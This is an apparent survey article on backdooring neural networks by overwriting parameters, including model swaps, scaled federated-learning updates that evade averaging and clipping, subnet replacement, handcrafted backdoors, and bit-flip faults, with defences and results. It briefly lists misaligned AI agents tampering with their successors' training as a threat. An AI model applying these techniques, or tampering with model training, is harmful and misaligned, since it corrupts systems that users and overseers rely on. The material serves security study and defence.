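# Corrupting a Model by Replacing Its Parameters, and Through the Hardware It Runs On

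## Where a model's parameters live and who can change them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, write a model as M<sub>θ</sub>, which takes an input x and returns M<sub>θ</sub>(x), where θ stands for all the parameters together. The program that evaluates the function is fairly short, and many models use the same one. The difference between a model that writes sound code and one that inserts security holes is mostly in θ, which is stored on disk as a long list of numbers.

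Anyone who can write to a model's parameters can change its behaviour without touching the training data or the program. They may use ordinary software to overwrite the parameters in a file or in memory. Hardware faults can also change the model's behaviour, because memory chips and processors can store or compute wrong values, and an attacker can sometimes cause these faults. Hardware can also leak the parameters, which helps an attacker who later wants to alter them.

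### One training step

Training starts with parameters that compute nothing useful and corrects them in small steps. In the forward pass, the network computes its output for an example with its current parameters. The loss is a number that measures how far this output is from the desired one. The training program then uses the loss to compute the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The update changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and a setting called the learning rate controls the size of the change.

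Take a network with one weight w, whose output is w times its input x. Let w be 1, x be 2 and the wanted output y be 3.

- Forward pass: wx = 1 × 2 = 2.
- Loss, as squared error: (wx − y)² = (2 − 3)² = 1.
- Gradient: 2x(wx − y) = 2 × 2 × (−1) = −4.
- Update, with a learning rate of 0.1: w = 1 − 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4.

The output is now 2.8 and the loss has fallen to 0.04. A real training run does this for billions of weights at once and averages the gradient over a batch of examples. Most runs also use an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients, so there are averages to save as well as weights.

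The same arithmetic applies if an intruder sets w to 5 between two steps. The next gradient is 2 × 2 × (10 − 3) = 28, and the update brings w down to 2.2. One step later it is 1.64, close to the ideal 1.5. But the gradient has x as a factor. If x is 0 in every training example, the gradient is also 0, so w stays at 5 and affects the output whenever the model receives an input in which x is not 0. Real optimisers complicate this a little (many shrink all weights slightly at every step), but in general training corrects an inserted value only to the extent that the loss on the training examples depends on it.

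### From initial values to the serving machine

Before the first training step, a program fills the parameters with small random numbers. Anyone who can edit that program, or a library it calls, can change those numbers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists "source code control" among the capabilities of an attacker in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and gives the random number generator as an example of what such an attacker might modify. Attackers can also exploit randomness after initialisation. The Dropout Attack of 2023, which NIST describes, manipulates the random choice of which units to switch off at each training step, which lowers the model's accuracy on classes the attacker picks. Many projects skip random initialisation and start from a model that somebody else has published, so the publisher sets the initial values.

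During training, the parameters are stored in the memory of accelerators, the graphics processors or similar chips that do the arithmetic. The training program changes nearly all the parameters at every step. Any other software with sufficient privileges on the machine could also change them, including software run by an administrator or by someone who has stolen an administrator's credentials. A hostile change looks like a legitimate one because the parameters are expected to change constantly.

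A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, far more than one accelerator holds, so developers split large models into pieces across many machines. They also keep several copies of each piece, train each copy on different examples, and combine the gradients so that the copies stay identical. A false gradient from one machine therefore reaches all the others. Any machine's operator could send a false gradient, as could anyone able to alter the traffic between machines. In federated learning, many more people could do so, because outside participants train on their own devices and send updates to a central server. NIST finds that attacks on the parameters are most prevalent in federated learning and in supply chains.

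The training program periodically saves a checkpoint, which contains a copy of the parameters and usually the optimiser's state. If a machine fails, the run resumes from the last checkpoint. Anyone who can write to the storage between the save and the resumption can change what the run resumes from. This often includes people who don't work on the training program, such as storage administrators, engineers on other projects with broad permissions, and backup operators.

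A finished model's parameters are saved in a file. If the developer publishes it, other people download it, convert it to another format, compress it, train it further and upload the result under a new name, and each of them can alter the parameters. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) warn in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, that some file formats, including Python's pickle, can run hidden code when a user loads the model. They recommend formats such as Safetensors and GGUF, which hold weights and no code. These formats don't stop someone from altering the weights, and a Safetensors file with corrupted weights loads without an error.

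On the serving machine, which answers users' requests, the parameters should no longer change. The operator, the staff who deploy new versions, and the administrators of a rented cloud server can still write to them. Another customer on the same physical machine may be able to disturb the memory through Rowhammer, a fault in memory chips that flips stored bits. If the model runs on a small device in the field, a person standing next to it may be able to change the parameters. Kiribuchi and colleagues add that many operators collect data from the running system and use it for periodic further training, which gives users an indirect influence on the next version's parameters.

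### Sabotage, subversion and backdoors

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) divide attacks on a model into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable or slower to run. Subversion makes it work for the attacker, and ranges from a political slant to hidden triggered behaviour to what they call secret loyalties, where the model pursues the attacker's interests on its own initiative, without a trigger. They name four kinds of attacker: nation-states, which they consider the most likely; insiders, from junior engineers to chief executives; misaligned AI agents, which might tamper with the training of their successors; and terrorist organisations. They leave out criminals who want money, because stealing the weights or using ordinary ransomware pays better.

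Banerjee and Aarne rank direct changes to weights below data poisoning as a threat because, they argue, such changes are easy to see. Setting weights to zero leaves the zeros behind, and adding random noise makes the loss jump away from the values that developers log with each checkpoint. This argument holds for crude sabotage but is much weaker for subversion that leaves ordinary performance unchanged. They also make an exception for the model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the real one with it.

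The standard form of such subversion is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen condition, the trigger, is met. In BadNets (2017), the first published attack of this kind on neural networks, the trigger was a small patch in an image, and the model assigned every image with the patch to the class the attacker had chosen. A trigger can also be a phrase, a style of code comment or, in hardware-dependent backdoors, a property of the machine running the model.

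Researchers judge a backdoor by clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If a classifier labels 9,400 of 10,000 ordinary images correctly and assigns 970 of 1,000 images patched with the trigger to the attacker's class, its clean accuracy is 94% and the attack success rate is 97%. The patched images must come from other classes, because otherwise the attack success rate would include images the model classified correctly. Neither measure is enough alone. For example, a model that labels every image a cat has a perfect attack success rate if the attacker's class is cat, but anyone who tests it will quickly notice its low clean accuracy.

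Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. For attacks on stored numbers, the important division is between white-box attackers, who know the parameters; grey-box attackers, who know the architecture but not the parameters; and black-box attackers, who see only inputs and outputs. The same terms apply to inspectors looking for corruption. NIST defines the terms a little differently. Its white-box attacker also knows the training data, and its grey-box category includes attackers who have the parameters but lack that data, so a paper's label is worth checking against its actual assumptions. Knowing the parameters is also separate from being able to change them. Anyone can study the weights of a published model, but this doesn't let them change the copy that a hospital runs. A storage administrator may be able to overwrite a checkpoint without knowing what the numbers do.

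### Writing to a model and reading from it

In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training examples rather than the parameters, and the developer's own training program then writes the corrupted parameters. Banerjee and Aarne describe poisoning public pre-training data as a "spray and pray" operation because the attacker cannot know whether the material will get past the filters or have the intended effect.

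Parameter replacement removes that uncertainty. The attacker overwrites some or all of the parameters with values that the training procedure did not produce, and can test those values beforehand on a private copy. The literature usually calls this model poisoning, but the term is broader. Kiribuchi and colleagues also apply it to tampering with the training program, and NIST uses it to include malicious updates in federated learning.

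An attacker can also change parameters through fault injection, which means deliberately causing the hardware to store or compute a wrong value, for instance with a voltage disturbance or an electromagnetic pulse. The attacker then needs no permission from the operating system to change the file or the memory, but has less control over the change, because the hardware limits which bits a fault can flip.

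A side channel leaks information through a physical or timing effect of a computation, such as the power a chip draws, its electromagnetic emission or the time an operation takes. Someone who records these effects can infer things about the model without changing its parameters.

The literature blurs this last distinction. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, divides side-channel attacks into passive and active ones and counts fault injection as active. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026) sorts hardware attacks similarly. This grouping has some basis, because an attacker can cause a fault in order to learn from the system's response. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) accordingly lists faults among the ways to copy a model. DeepSteal, published in 2022, used bit flips from Rowhammer to recover part of a network's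 weights. Even then, the fault itself is a write, and the reading happens afterwards. It seems clearest to keep "fault" for interference and "side channel" for observation, whatever the attacker hopes to gain. An attacker can also combine the two by first reading the parameters and then using that white-box knowledge to choose what to write.

### How a weight becomes bits

The effect of a flipped bit on a weight depends on the number format. *The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026) compares several formats, three of which matter most here.

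| Format | Layout | Range |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits, 23 mantissa bits | about ±3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 1 sign bit, 5 exponent bits, 10 mantissa bits | about ±65,500 |
| INT8 | 8-bit signed integer, with a separate scale | −128 to 127, times the scale |

FP32 and FP16 are floating-point formats, a binary version of scientific notation. The sign bit s makes the number positive or negative, the exponent e sets its order of magnitude, and the mantissa m supplies the digits. The value in FP32 is (−1)<sup>s</sup> × 2<sup>e−127</sup> × 1.m, and FP16 uses 15 instead of 127. An exponent of all ones is reserved for infinity and for "not a number" (NaN), the result of an invalid calculation.

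The weight 0.5 in FP32 has s = 0, e = 126 and an empty mantissa. Flipping the sign bit turns it into −0.5. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes it by about 0.00000006, which is too little to affect any network. Flipping the highest exponent bit raises e from 126 to 254 and the weight to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In FP16, the same flip turns 0.5 into 32,768. Large language models often use a third floating-point format, bfloat16, which has only 16 bits but keeps the eight exponent bits of FP32, so its weights can jump as far as FP32 weights.

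INT8 weights come from quantisation, which converts trained weights to small integers to save memory. The stored integer is q = round(r/S) + Z, where r is the original weight, S is the scale and Z is an offset that is often 0. With a scale of 0.01 and an offset of 0, the weight 0.5 becomes the integer 50. In two's complement, the usual code for signed integers, the most significant bit counts for −128 and the other seven for 64, 32 and so on down to 1. Flipping the top bit therefore turns 50 into −78 and the weight into −0.78. This is the largest change one flip can make to this weight, whereas one flip in a 32-bit floating-point weight can raise it to about 10³⁸.

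Breier and colleagues compared floating-point and integer weights on four image classifiers. They loaded the weights into a 4-megabyte memory chip, hit it with a single electromagnetic pulse, read the contents back and ran the damaged network on a separate, intact processor. The pulse corrupted between 6% and 7.5% of the bits on average, whatever the format. In both floating-point formats, accuracy collapsed almost completely. The weights in one part of an FP32 network ranged from −1.04 to 0.76 before the pulse and spanned nearly the whole range of the format afterwards. About 1.3% of FP32 weights became NaN, which spreads through every later calculation it enters. The 8-bit version of VGG-11, a relatively large network, stayed near its undamaged accuracy of 68%. The integer networks lost less accuracy even though each pulse could reach more of their weights, since the chip holds four million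 INT8 weights but only one million FP32 weights.

This protection doesn't cover the scale S, which is also stored, usually in floating point, and multiplies every weight in its group. A bit flip in the exponent of S can change every weight in a channel by more than any flip in an INT8 weight could change that one weight.

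## Replacing the whole model

An attacker who can replace every parameter doesn't have to work out which ones matter. They can train a corrupted model on their own machines and then replace the real one, most directly by overwriting a checkpoint file. In federated learning, a participant can also replace the server's model with the corrupted one by sending the server one very large update.

### Model swaps

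Banerjee and Aarne worry more about model swaps than about other direct changes to weights, probably because a swap leaves none of the traces of cruder tampering. The attacker trained the replacement normally, so its weights have the usual spread of values, and its loss can be close to the loss logged for the real checkpoint.

Casual checks are unlikely to find the swap either. A program that loads a checkpoint looks for an array of the right name and shape for each layer. Two models with the same architecture have the same names and shapes, and usually the same file size, so either one loads without an error. Engineers then typically run a benchmark, but a backdoored model can match the original's accuracy on clean inputs. Small differences attract little attention because scores vary between runs when a model picks its words partly at random, and they should change between checkpoints during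 training. An engineer could find most swaps by comparing both models' raw outputs on the same inputs, but would need a copy of the original that the attacker hasn't altered.

The attacker's main difficulty is making a replacement that performs as well as the original. Training one from scratch costs about as much as training the original did, which almost no one can afford for the largest models. Fine-tuning a copy of the real model is far cheaper. If the developer built on published weights, the attacker can download those and start from a model similar to the real one. For a proprietary model, the attacker must steal the weights or already have inside access. Banerjee and Aarne warn of the attack but do not demonstrate it on a real system. To defend against it, they propose computing checksums of the weights and signing each checkpoint. Researchers have tested the federated version of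 the attack many times since 2018.

### How a server averages updates

In each round of federated learning, the server picks m of the n participants, known as clients, and sends them the current global model G. Client i trains this model on its own data for a short time, which gives a local model L<sub>i</sub>, and sends back the difference L<sub>i</sub> − G. The server adds up the differences and moves the global model by a fraction of the sum:

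G′ = G + (η/n) Σ (L<sub>i</sub> − G)

Here η is the server's learning rate. If η equals n/m, the new model is the average of the local models, and smaller values give smaller steps. Private data, such as what people type on their phones, never leave the device. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2024) list Google's GBoard and Apple's QuickType keyboards among the applications of federated learning in *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems*. Some systems add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates.

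A client that only trains on bad data has little influence under this rule. Suppose a parameter is 0.50 in the global model and 0.80 in the attacker's local model, and η/n is 1/100. The attacker's update of 0.30 moves the global value to 0.503, and the honest clients' updates soon undo the change.

### Scaling the update to replace the model

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that a client can undo this dilution by enlarging its update before it sends it. Let X be the model the attacker wants the server to end up with, L̃ the model the attacker submits, and S the sum of all the other clients' updates. The attacker wants G′ to equal X, so

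X = G + (η/n) [(L̃ − G) + S].

Subtracting G, multiplying by n/η and rearranging gives

L̃ = (n/η)(X − G) + G − S.

The attacker doesn't know S, because the other clients are training at the same time. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore assume that the other updates nearly cancel, so that S is close to zero. This is plausible late in training. The global model has by then learned what the clients' data have in common, and the remaining updates reflect the peculiarities of each client and point in different directions. The submission becomes

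L̃ ≈ (n/η)(X − G) + G.

Substituting this into the server's rule gives G′ = X + (η/n)S. So even if the other updates don't cancel, the server gets the attacker's model plus the step that the honest clients would have caused anyway. Early in training this step is large and can overwrite the backdoor, but later it changes the model little.

If n/η = 100, the parameter's current value G is 0.50, and the attacker's target X is 0.80, the attacker submits 100 × (0.80 − 0.50) + 0.50 = 30.5. This is an update of 30, which the server multiplies by 1/100, so the parameter rises by 0.30 to 0.80 when the honest updates add up to 0. If they add up to 0.4, it ends at 0.804.

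An update of 30 is easy to spot when the honest ones are small. If the server limits every update to size 2, the attacker contributes only 2/100, which moves the average to 0.52, one fifteenth of the way to 0.80. Reaching 0.80 would take fifteen such updates, from several clients or over several rounds, and the honest clients would have to leave the parameter unchanged in the meantime.

### The original experiments

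Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on two tasks. For image classification, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They divided its 50,000 training images unevenly among 100 clients, and the server picked ten clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain cars as birds. The trigger was a natural feature of the picture (green paint, racing stripes, or a striped wall in the background), and only the attacker had training images with that feature. For word prediction, they treated each of 83,293 Reddit users as a client and picked 100 per round. The trigger was the beginning of a sentence, and the attacker wanted the model to suggest a particular next word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". The scaling factor n/η was 100 in both tasks.

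In the single-shot test, one attacker took part in one round. The attack success rate rose at once to almost 100% and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the main task stayed the same. Data poisoning by one client in one round failed to introduce the backdoor. In another test, attackers took part whenever the server happened to pick them. In the image task, an attacker who controlled 1% of the clients did as well as a data poisoner who controlled 20%. In word prediction, controlling 0.01% of the clients, or about eight, was enough for an average success rate of 50%. Data poisoning needed 2.5% for a similar effect, or about 2,080 clients, although the paper's introduction gives the number as 400.

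The attack also worked with scaling factors below 100, which bring the global model only part of the way to X. A single update could carry ten trigger sentences. The model completed each as the attacker wanted at least 90% of the time, and its main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%.

The success rates for images come from only three held-out photographs per feature, which the team rotated and cropped to make 1,000 test images, so they are weak evidence about green cars in general. Shi and colleagues dispute that the main task stays intact. The attacker trains X on one client's data, and a model that suits one client may do badly for the others if their data differ a lot. In their test on predicting loan status, whole-model scaling lowered main-task accuracy by about 21.3%, which an operator who tests the model after every round would notice. Their own attack changes only neurons that training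 rarely updates, and it lowered accuracy by about 4.3%. It also worked on four existing federated learning platforms, including TensorFlow Federated.

### Limiting the size of updates

The simplest reply is norm clipping. The norm of an update is its overall length, the square root of the sum of the squares of all its entries. The server picks a bound M, and if an update Δ is longer than M, it shrinks every entry by the same factor:

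Δ → Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/M)

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested this on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' sevens as ones. Unlike the 2018 experiments, these let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the same sevens, which is probably closer to real use. One attacker took part in every round, knew the bound, and trained a backdoored model that stayed within it.

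In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates had a norm below 2. A bound of 3 stopped the attack and had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. A bound of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little random noise to the clipped updates weakened the attack further, again with little effect on accuracy. Sun and colleagues also found that the attack became much weaker when the attacker controlled less than 1% of the clients. They point out that a realistic mobile system may have ten million users, so 1% would be 100,000 compromised phones.

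Bagdasaryan and colleagues were less optimistic about clipping. In their word-prediction task, with 1,000 clients per round and both clipping and noise, the attack still worked for some sentences if the attacker controlled 5% of the clients in the round. Settings strict enough to stop it also greatly lowered the model's accuracy on its main task. Differences in the two teams' data may explain much of the disagreement, because a bound that is too tight also shrinks honest updates. Digit images from different writers seem to produce updates of similar size, so a bound slightly above that size does little harm. Reddit users write about very different things, so their updates probably vary more in size.

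### Replacing the average

Robust aggregation combines the updates with a rule other than a plain average. The simplest is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value for each parameter separately. If nine clients send updates close to 0 and an attacker sends 30, the median is close to 0, and it would be the same if the attacker sent 3,000. Another rule, Krum, adds up the distances from each submitted model to its nearest neighbours and takes the model with the smallest total as the next global model. Its variant Multi-Krum averages several of the models with the smallest totals.

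Both rules treat unusual updates as suspect, but in federated learning honest updates are often unusual. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their word predictor without any attack, using the median lowered its accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2%. Krum made their attack easier. Late in training, honest updates scatter in all directions, so a backdoored model very close to the current global model is nearer to its neighbours than the honest models are to theirs. In a test with 1,000 clients in one round, Krum selected the attackers' model with high probability even when attackers were a very small share of the clients. The attackers didn't need to scale up their update, because Krum doesn't average updates.

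Later defences combine several methods. *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) lists what each defence has to observe, which determines where an operator can use it.

| Defence | What the server does | What it needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | Shrinks updates longer than a bound | Each update |
| Median | Takes the middle value of each parameter | Each update |
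| Krum | Picks the model closest to its neighbours | Each update |
| FLAME | Groups similar updates, clips them and adds noise | Each update |
| FLTrust | Compares updates with one computed on trusted data | Each update, plus clean data of its own |

All five conflict with secure aggregation, which hides the individual updates. Sun and colleagues suggested that clients could prove cryptographically that their updates stay within the bound without revealing them, but doing this efficiently was still an open research problem in 2019.

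### Attacks that adapted

An attacker who knows the defence can train the corrupted model to evade it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did this in 2018 with a method they named constrain-and-scale. They added a term to the attacker's loss that rises as the model looks more anomalous to the server's detector, so training favours a model that has the backdoor and passes the check. Several attackers in the same round can also split one large update between them. With five attackers among 100 clients, each update was an ordinary size, and the attack success rate was still 50%.

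Other teams looked for backdoors that need smaller changes. *FTA* (2023) introduced an attack that adapts its trigger instead of using a fixed patch, and therefore needs a smaller update. In its tests on three image datasets, norm clipping seriously weakened earlier attacks but had much less effect on the new one. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, changed only the few layers that carry the backdoor and got past seven defences with 10% of the clients. Clipping and filtering had made it difficult to replace the whole model in a single round, so attackers turned to smaller changes over many rounds.

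### The contest in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 it was hard to tell from the literature whether attacks or defences were ahead. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, built a common test system with 14 attacks and 17 defences because earlier papers had used such different settings. Some let one attacker in for a single round, others put every attacker in every round, and they also differed in how unevenly they divided the data. Dao and colleagues also found programming errors. The code for the A3FL attack allowed pixel values that no real image can have, and correcting this made the attack much weaker. An error in the code for the 3DFed attack made a competing defence look worse than it was. They also object to defences such as FLTrust that give the server clean data of its own, because the purpose of federated learning is to keep the data with the clients.

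Dao and colleagues mainly test attacks over many rounds, with the server picking clients at random, because they consider this more practical than single-shot replacement. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) similarly describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic. The attack still works against a server with no defence. Lian and colleagues repeated a scaled single-shot attack on CIFAR-10, in which attackers submitted enlarged updates in four separate rounds, and measured success rates of 90% to 98% after the last of these rounds.

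Lian and colleagues' main result is that the success of a distributed backdoor, in which several attackers each train on one piece of the trigger, depends more on the number of malicious updates than on how the attackers divide the trigger. Many earlier papers had reported that splitting the trigger makes a backdoor stronger, but they compared several attackers who had pieces of the trigger with a single attacker who had all of it. Lian and colleagues varied the number of attackers and the splitting separately in 875 training runs. Adding attackers raised the success rate in every comparison, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions had equal tuning. In the scaled setting, one attacker who submitted four times came within 6.1 points of four attackers who submitted once each.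 This is consistent with how clipping works, since it limits how far each update can move the model and an attacker therefore needs more updates to move it further.

*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) looks for the layers on which the clients' updates disagree most and uses only those layers to identify suspicious clients. It then replaces those layers in a suspicious update with the same layers from a similar, trusted client. In the paper's own tests, attack success stayed below 2.1%, and the method wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of honest clients, compared with 31–32% for the nearest defence of similar strength. Main-task accuracy stayed within three percentage points of plain averaging. The tests covered three families of attack, all several years old. The method also assumes that more than half of the clients are honest.

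Older rules are still in use, with mixed results. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) found that Krum, combined with models partly adapted to each client, was the strongest of the defences it compared, and proposed testing norm clipping next, as an alternative that needs less computation. *Bypassing Krum* (Subramanian, 2026) reported an attack that consistently gets past Krum and Multi-Krum by placing the malicious update close to its likely neighbours. How well Krum works therefore depends largely on whether the attacker has prepared for it.

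Most of these experiments use small models. BackFed's have fewer than 20 million parameters, so the success rates may not carry over to large language models. The conflict with privacy applies at any model size. FedSurrogate also needs access to each client's update, so an operator who uses secure aggregation can't run it in its present form. Lian and colleagues describe attacks that coordinate several clients so that each update looks harmless but the sum carries the backdoor. Checks on the combined model are less vulnerable to these attacks, but according to Lian and colleagues they either reduce ordinary accuracy or need trusted data or hardware.

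## Replacing a small part of a network

A model swap needs a second model that performs as well as the first. An attacker can avoid most of the work of producing one by keeping the victim's parameters and overwriting only a narrow part of the network, called a subnet, with a subnet that detects the trigger. *Subnet Replacement* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), a short paper, proposed this method, and *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) tested it on more networks. Other attacks edit the existing weights instead of replacing a block of them. Researchers first tried both approaches on image classifiers and later on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

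### How subnet replacement works

A neural network computes its answer in layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer's units by its weights, adds up the products and passes the result on. In image classifiers most units are channels, which output a grid of values instead of one number, but they connect in the same pattern. The last layer outputs one number for each class, called a logit, and the model picks the class with the highest logit.

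The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker trains a very narrow network with the same sequence of layers as the victim, usually with one unit per layer. Its single output s(x) should be close to 0 for an ordinary image x and close to a large number a for T(x), the same image with the trigger. Training therefore minimises the average of s(x)² + λ(s(T(x)) − a)², where λ sets how much the second goal counts.
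2. The attacker picks one unit in each of the victim's layers except the last, and overwrites the weights that connect these units with the trained ones.
3. All weights between these units and the rest of the network become zero, in both directions.
4. The last unit of the subnet gets a weight of 1 to the target class and 0 to all other classes.

Suppose a is 20, and the victim's logits for a picture of a cat are 9 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for bird. Without the trigger, the subnet adds roughly 0 to the bird logit, and the prediction is still cat. With the trigger, it adds 20, which raises the bird logit to 21 and changes the prediction to bird.

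Because of the zeros, the attacker doesn't need the victim's parameter values. The first unit of the subnet takes input only from the image, the second only from the first, and so on. The output s(x) therefore depends only on the image and the attacker's weights, and it is the same in every network with that architecture. The victim's other weights matter only because a has to be larger than the target class's usual distance from the winning logit. Earlier attacks computed gradients on each victim to choose which weights to change. Here a grey-box attacker can train the subnet once and write it into any number of models. Many deployed models use one of a few public architectures, so the attacker can often find out which one a victim uses.

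The attacker also needs images similar to those the victim will see, though not their labels. Qi and colleagues assume the attacker has a small number of these images, but in their experiments they trained the subnet on the whole CIFAR-10 training set, or on about 20,000 photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes.

Qi and colleagues replaced the subnet on their own laboratory machines while a program was loading the model, so the file on disk did not change. Overwriting a whole subnet through memory faults would be harder.

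### How many weights change

Suppose two neighbouring layers have 100 units each, and the subnet uses one unit in each layer. The weights between the layers form a 100 by 100 matrix, with a column for each unit in the first layer and a row for each unit in the second. The attacker sets 99 weights in the row of the subnet's second-layer unit to zero, so that it receives no input from the other 99 units in the first layer. The attacker also sets 99 weights in the column of the subnet's first-layer unit to zero, so that it doesn't affect the other 99 units in the second layer. The weight where the row and column cross connects the two subnet units and gets its value from the attacker's training. The attack therefore replaces 99 + 99 + 1 = 199 of the 10,000 weights, or 1.99%.

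Between two layers of n units each, the attacker overwrites 2n − 1 of the n² weights, a share of roughly 2/n, which falls as layers get wider. For two layers of 20 units, the attacker overwrites 39 of 400 connections, or almost 10%. The share drops to 0.39%, or 1,023 of 262,144 connections, between two layers of 512 channels, the widest convolutional layers in the VGG-16 image classifier.

Qi and colleagues report that the subnet takes up less than 0.05% of VGG-16's capacity. This seems to count only the weights inside the subnet, but most of the overwritten weights are the zeros around it. In the 100 by 100 example, 199 weights are overwritten, of which one belongs to the subnet and 198 are zeros. Banerjee and Aarne point out that zeroed weights are easy to see. This applies here too, at least for an inspector who looks at individual weights, because an unpruned network rarely contains whole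 rows and columns of exact zeros.

### The accuracy cost

In the first paper, Qi and colleagues trained ten VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting values and attacked each one. On average, the attack success rate rose from 0.77% to 96.01%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.31%. The second paper covered more architectures, including publicly available ImageNet classifiers. For each of these, the team replaced ten randomly chosen subnets, one at a time. The accuracies below are top-1, meaning the share of images for which the correct class has the highest logit.

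| ImageNet classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after, ten random choices | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 73.36% | 69.30% to 72.78% | 1.28 points |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37% | 59.02% to 75.10% | 5.68 points |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.88% | 38.97% to 64.10% | 13.56 points |

The attack success rate was at least 99.8% in all of these runs. The paper's supplement also gives a result for one fixed choice of subnet in each network. In ResNet-101, that choice lowered accuracy from 77.37% to 72.67%, with a 100% attack success rate.

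The backdoor works equally well wherever the attacker puts it, because the subnet doesn't depend on the rest of the network. How visible it is depends on what the overwritten channels did before, and an attacker who can't see the weights can't know that. In ResNet-101, a blind choice may lower accuracy by 2 points or by 18. An operator who knows the published accuracy and repeats the full ImageNet test would notice even the smaller loss, since chance moves a result on 50,000 images by only about 0.2 points. On 1,000 images, chance moves it by about 1.3 points, so a loss of 2 points could easily go unnoticed.

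Median losses understate the attack's risk to the attacker. The second paper reports a median accuracy loss of 3.45 points for ten ResNet-110 networks trained on CIFAR-10. According to the supplement, seven of them lost less than 8 points, but the other three fell from 92% to 69%, from 91% to 58%, and from 93% to 28%. The mean loss is 14.6 points. An attacker with a copy of the victim's weights could test several positions in private and use the least harmful one. This is easy for a published model, but the attacker then needs the weights as well as the architecture.

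The CIFAR-10 success rates in the second paper are probably slightly too high, because the triggered images seem to include real birds, the target class. The undamaged networks labelled about 10% of the triggered images as birds, and birds make up 10% of the test set. The error is small where the success rate is above 99%.

A subnet can also lower accuracy by responding to ordinary images. One channel per layer is enough to recognise a fixed patch, but Qi and colleagues had more trouble with complicated triggers. When the trigger was a photo filter over the whole image, even a three-channel subnet failed to distinguish some filtered pictures from ordinary ones. On VGG-16, raising attack success from 18% to 92% lowered accuracy from 70% to 63%. They also trained a two-channel subnet to recognise a trigger photographed in a real scene, using rotated, resized and brightened copies of the trigger.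 It worked in 21 of 28 photographs, and ImageNet accuracy fell to 67%.

### Handcrafted backdoors

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, use units already in the victim network. Their attacker is a company that trains a model for a customer, or someone who alters a published model and passes it on. The attacker has white-box access to the model but needs only 50 to 250 sample images and no access to the original training data.

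The attacker first switches off units one at a time and measures accuracy on the samples, to find units that contribute little to it. Some of these respond differently when the trigger is present. The attacker enlarges the weights leading into these responsive units until their values for ordinary and triggered images barely overlap, then strengthens their connections to the target class. In convolutional layers, the attacker also inserts a few filters with the same pattern as the trigger, which respond strongly to it. Unlike subnet replacement, this method leaves the units connected to the rest of the network, and the attacker can check accuracy after each change.

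In tests on four image datasets, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time, and accuracy stayed within about three percentage points of the original. Accuracy fell most on handwritten digits, from 97% to 94%, and on photographs of house numbers, from 89% to 86%. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it fell from 92% to 91%.

These losses look smaller than those from subnet replacement, which makes sense because the attacker can choose the units by testing them. But the two sets of experiments are hard to compare. Hong and colleagues didn't test ImageNet classifiers, where subnet replacement caused the largest losses. In their CIFAR-10 and face-recognition tests, they also adjusted the trigger pattern to suit the network, so the attacker was not entirely free to choose it.

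They tested the backdoors against several defences, most of which other researchers had designed for backdoors that come from poisoned data.

| Defence | What the defender does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for a small pattern that moves all images into one class | Detection rate of 10% or less with a large trigger |
| Fine-tuning | Continues training on clean data | Attack success fell by about 11% at most |
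| Fine-pruning | Removes filters that are inactive on clean images | Attack success still at least 81% after accuracy had dropped by 5% |
| Noise or clipping | Disturbs all weights slightly or limits their range | Attack success still above 98% |
| Outlier test | Looks for unusual values among the weights | Hard to tell edited models from clean ones |

The results on Neural Cleanse come from the handwritten digits, where the low detection rate required a trigger of at least 12 by 12 pixels. A trigger that size covers 144 of the image's 784 pixels, nearly a fifth, so a person looking at the input would see it at once. With a trigger of 8 by 8 pixels, the attacker could reduce detection to 0% by accepting an attack success rate of 93%. The handcrafted backdoors survived fine-pruning better than poisoned ones on house numbers, but worse on CIFAR-10.

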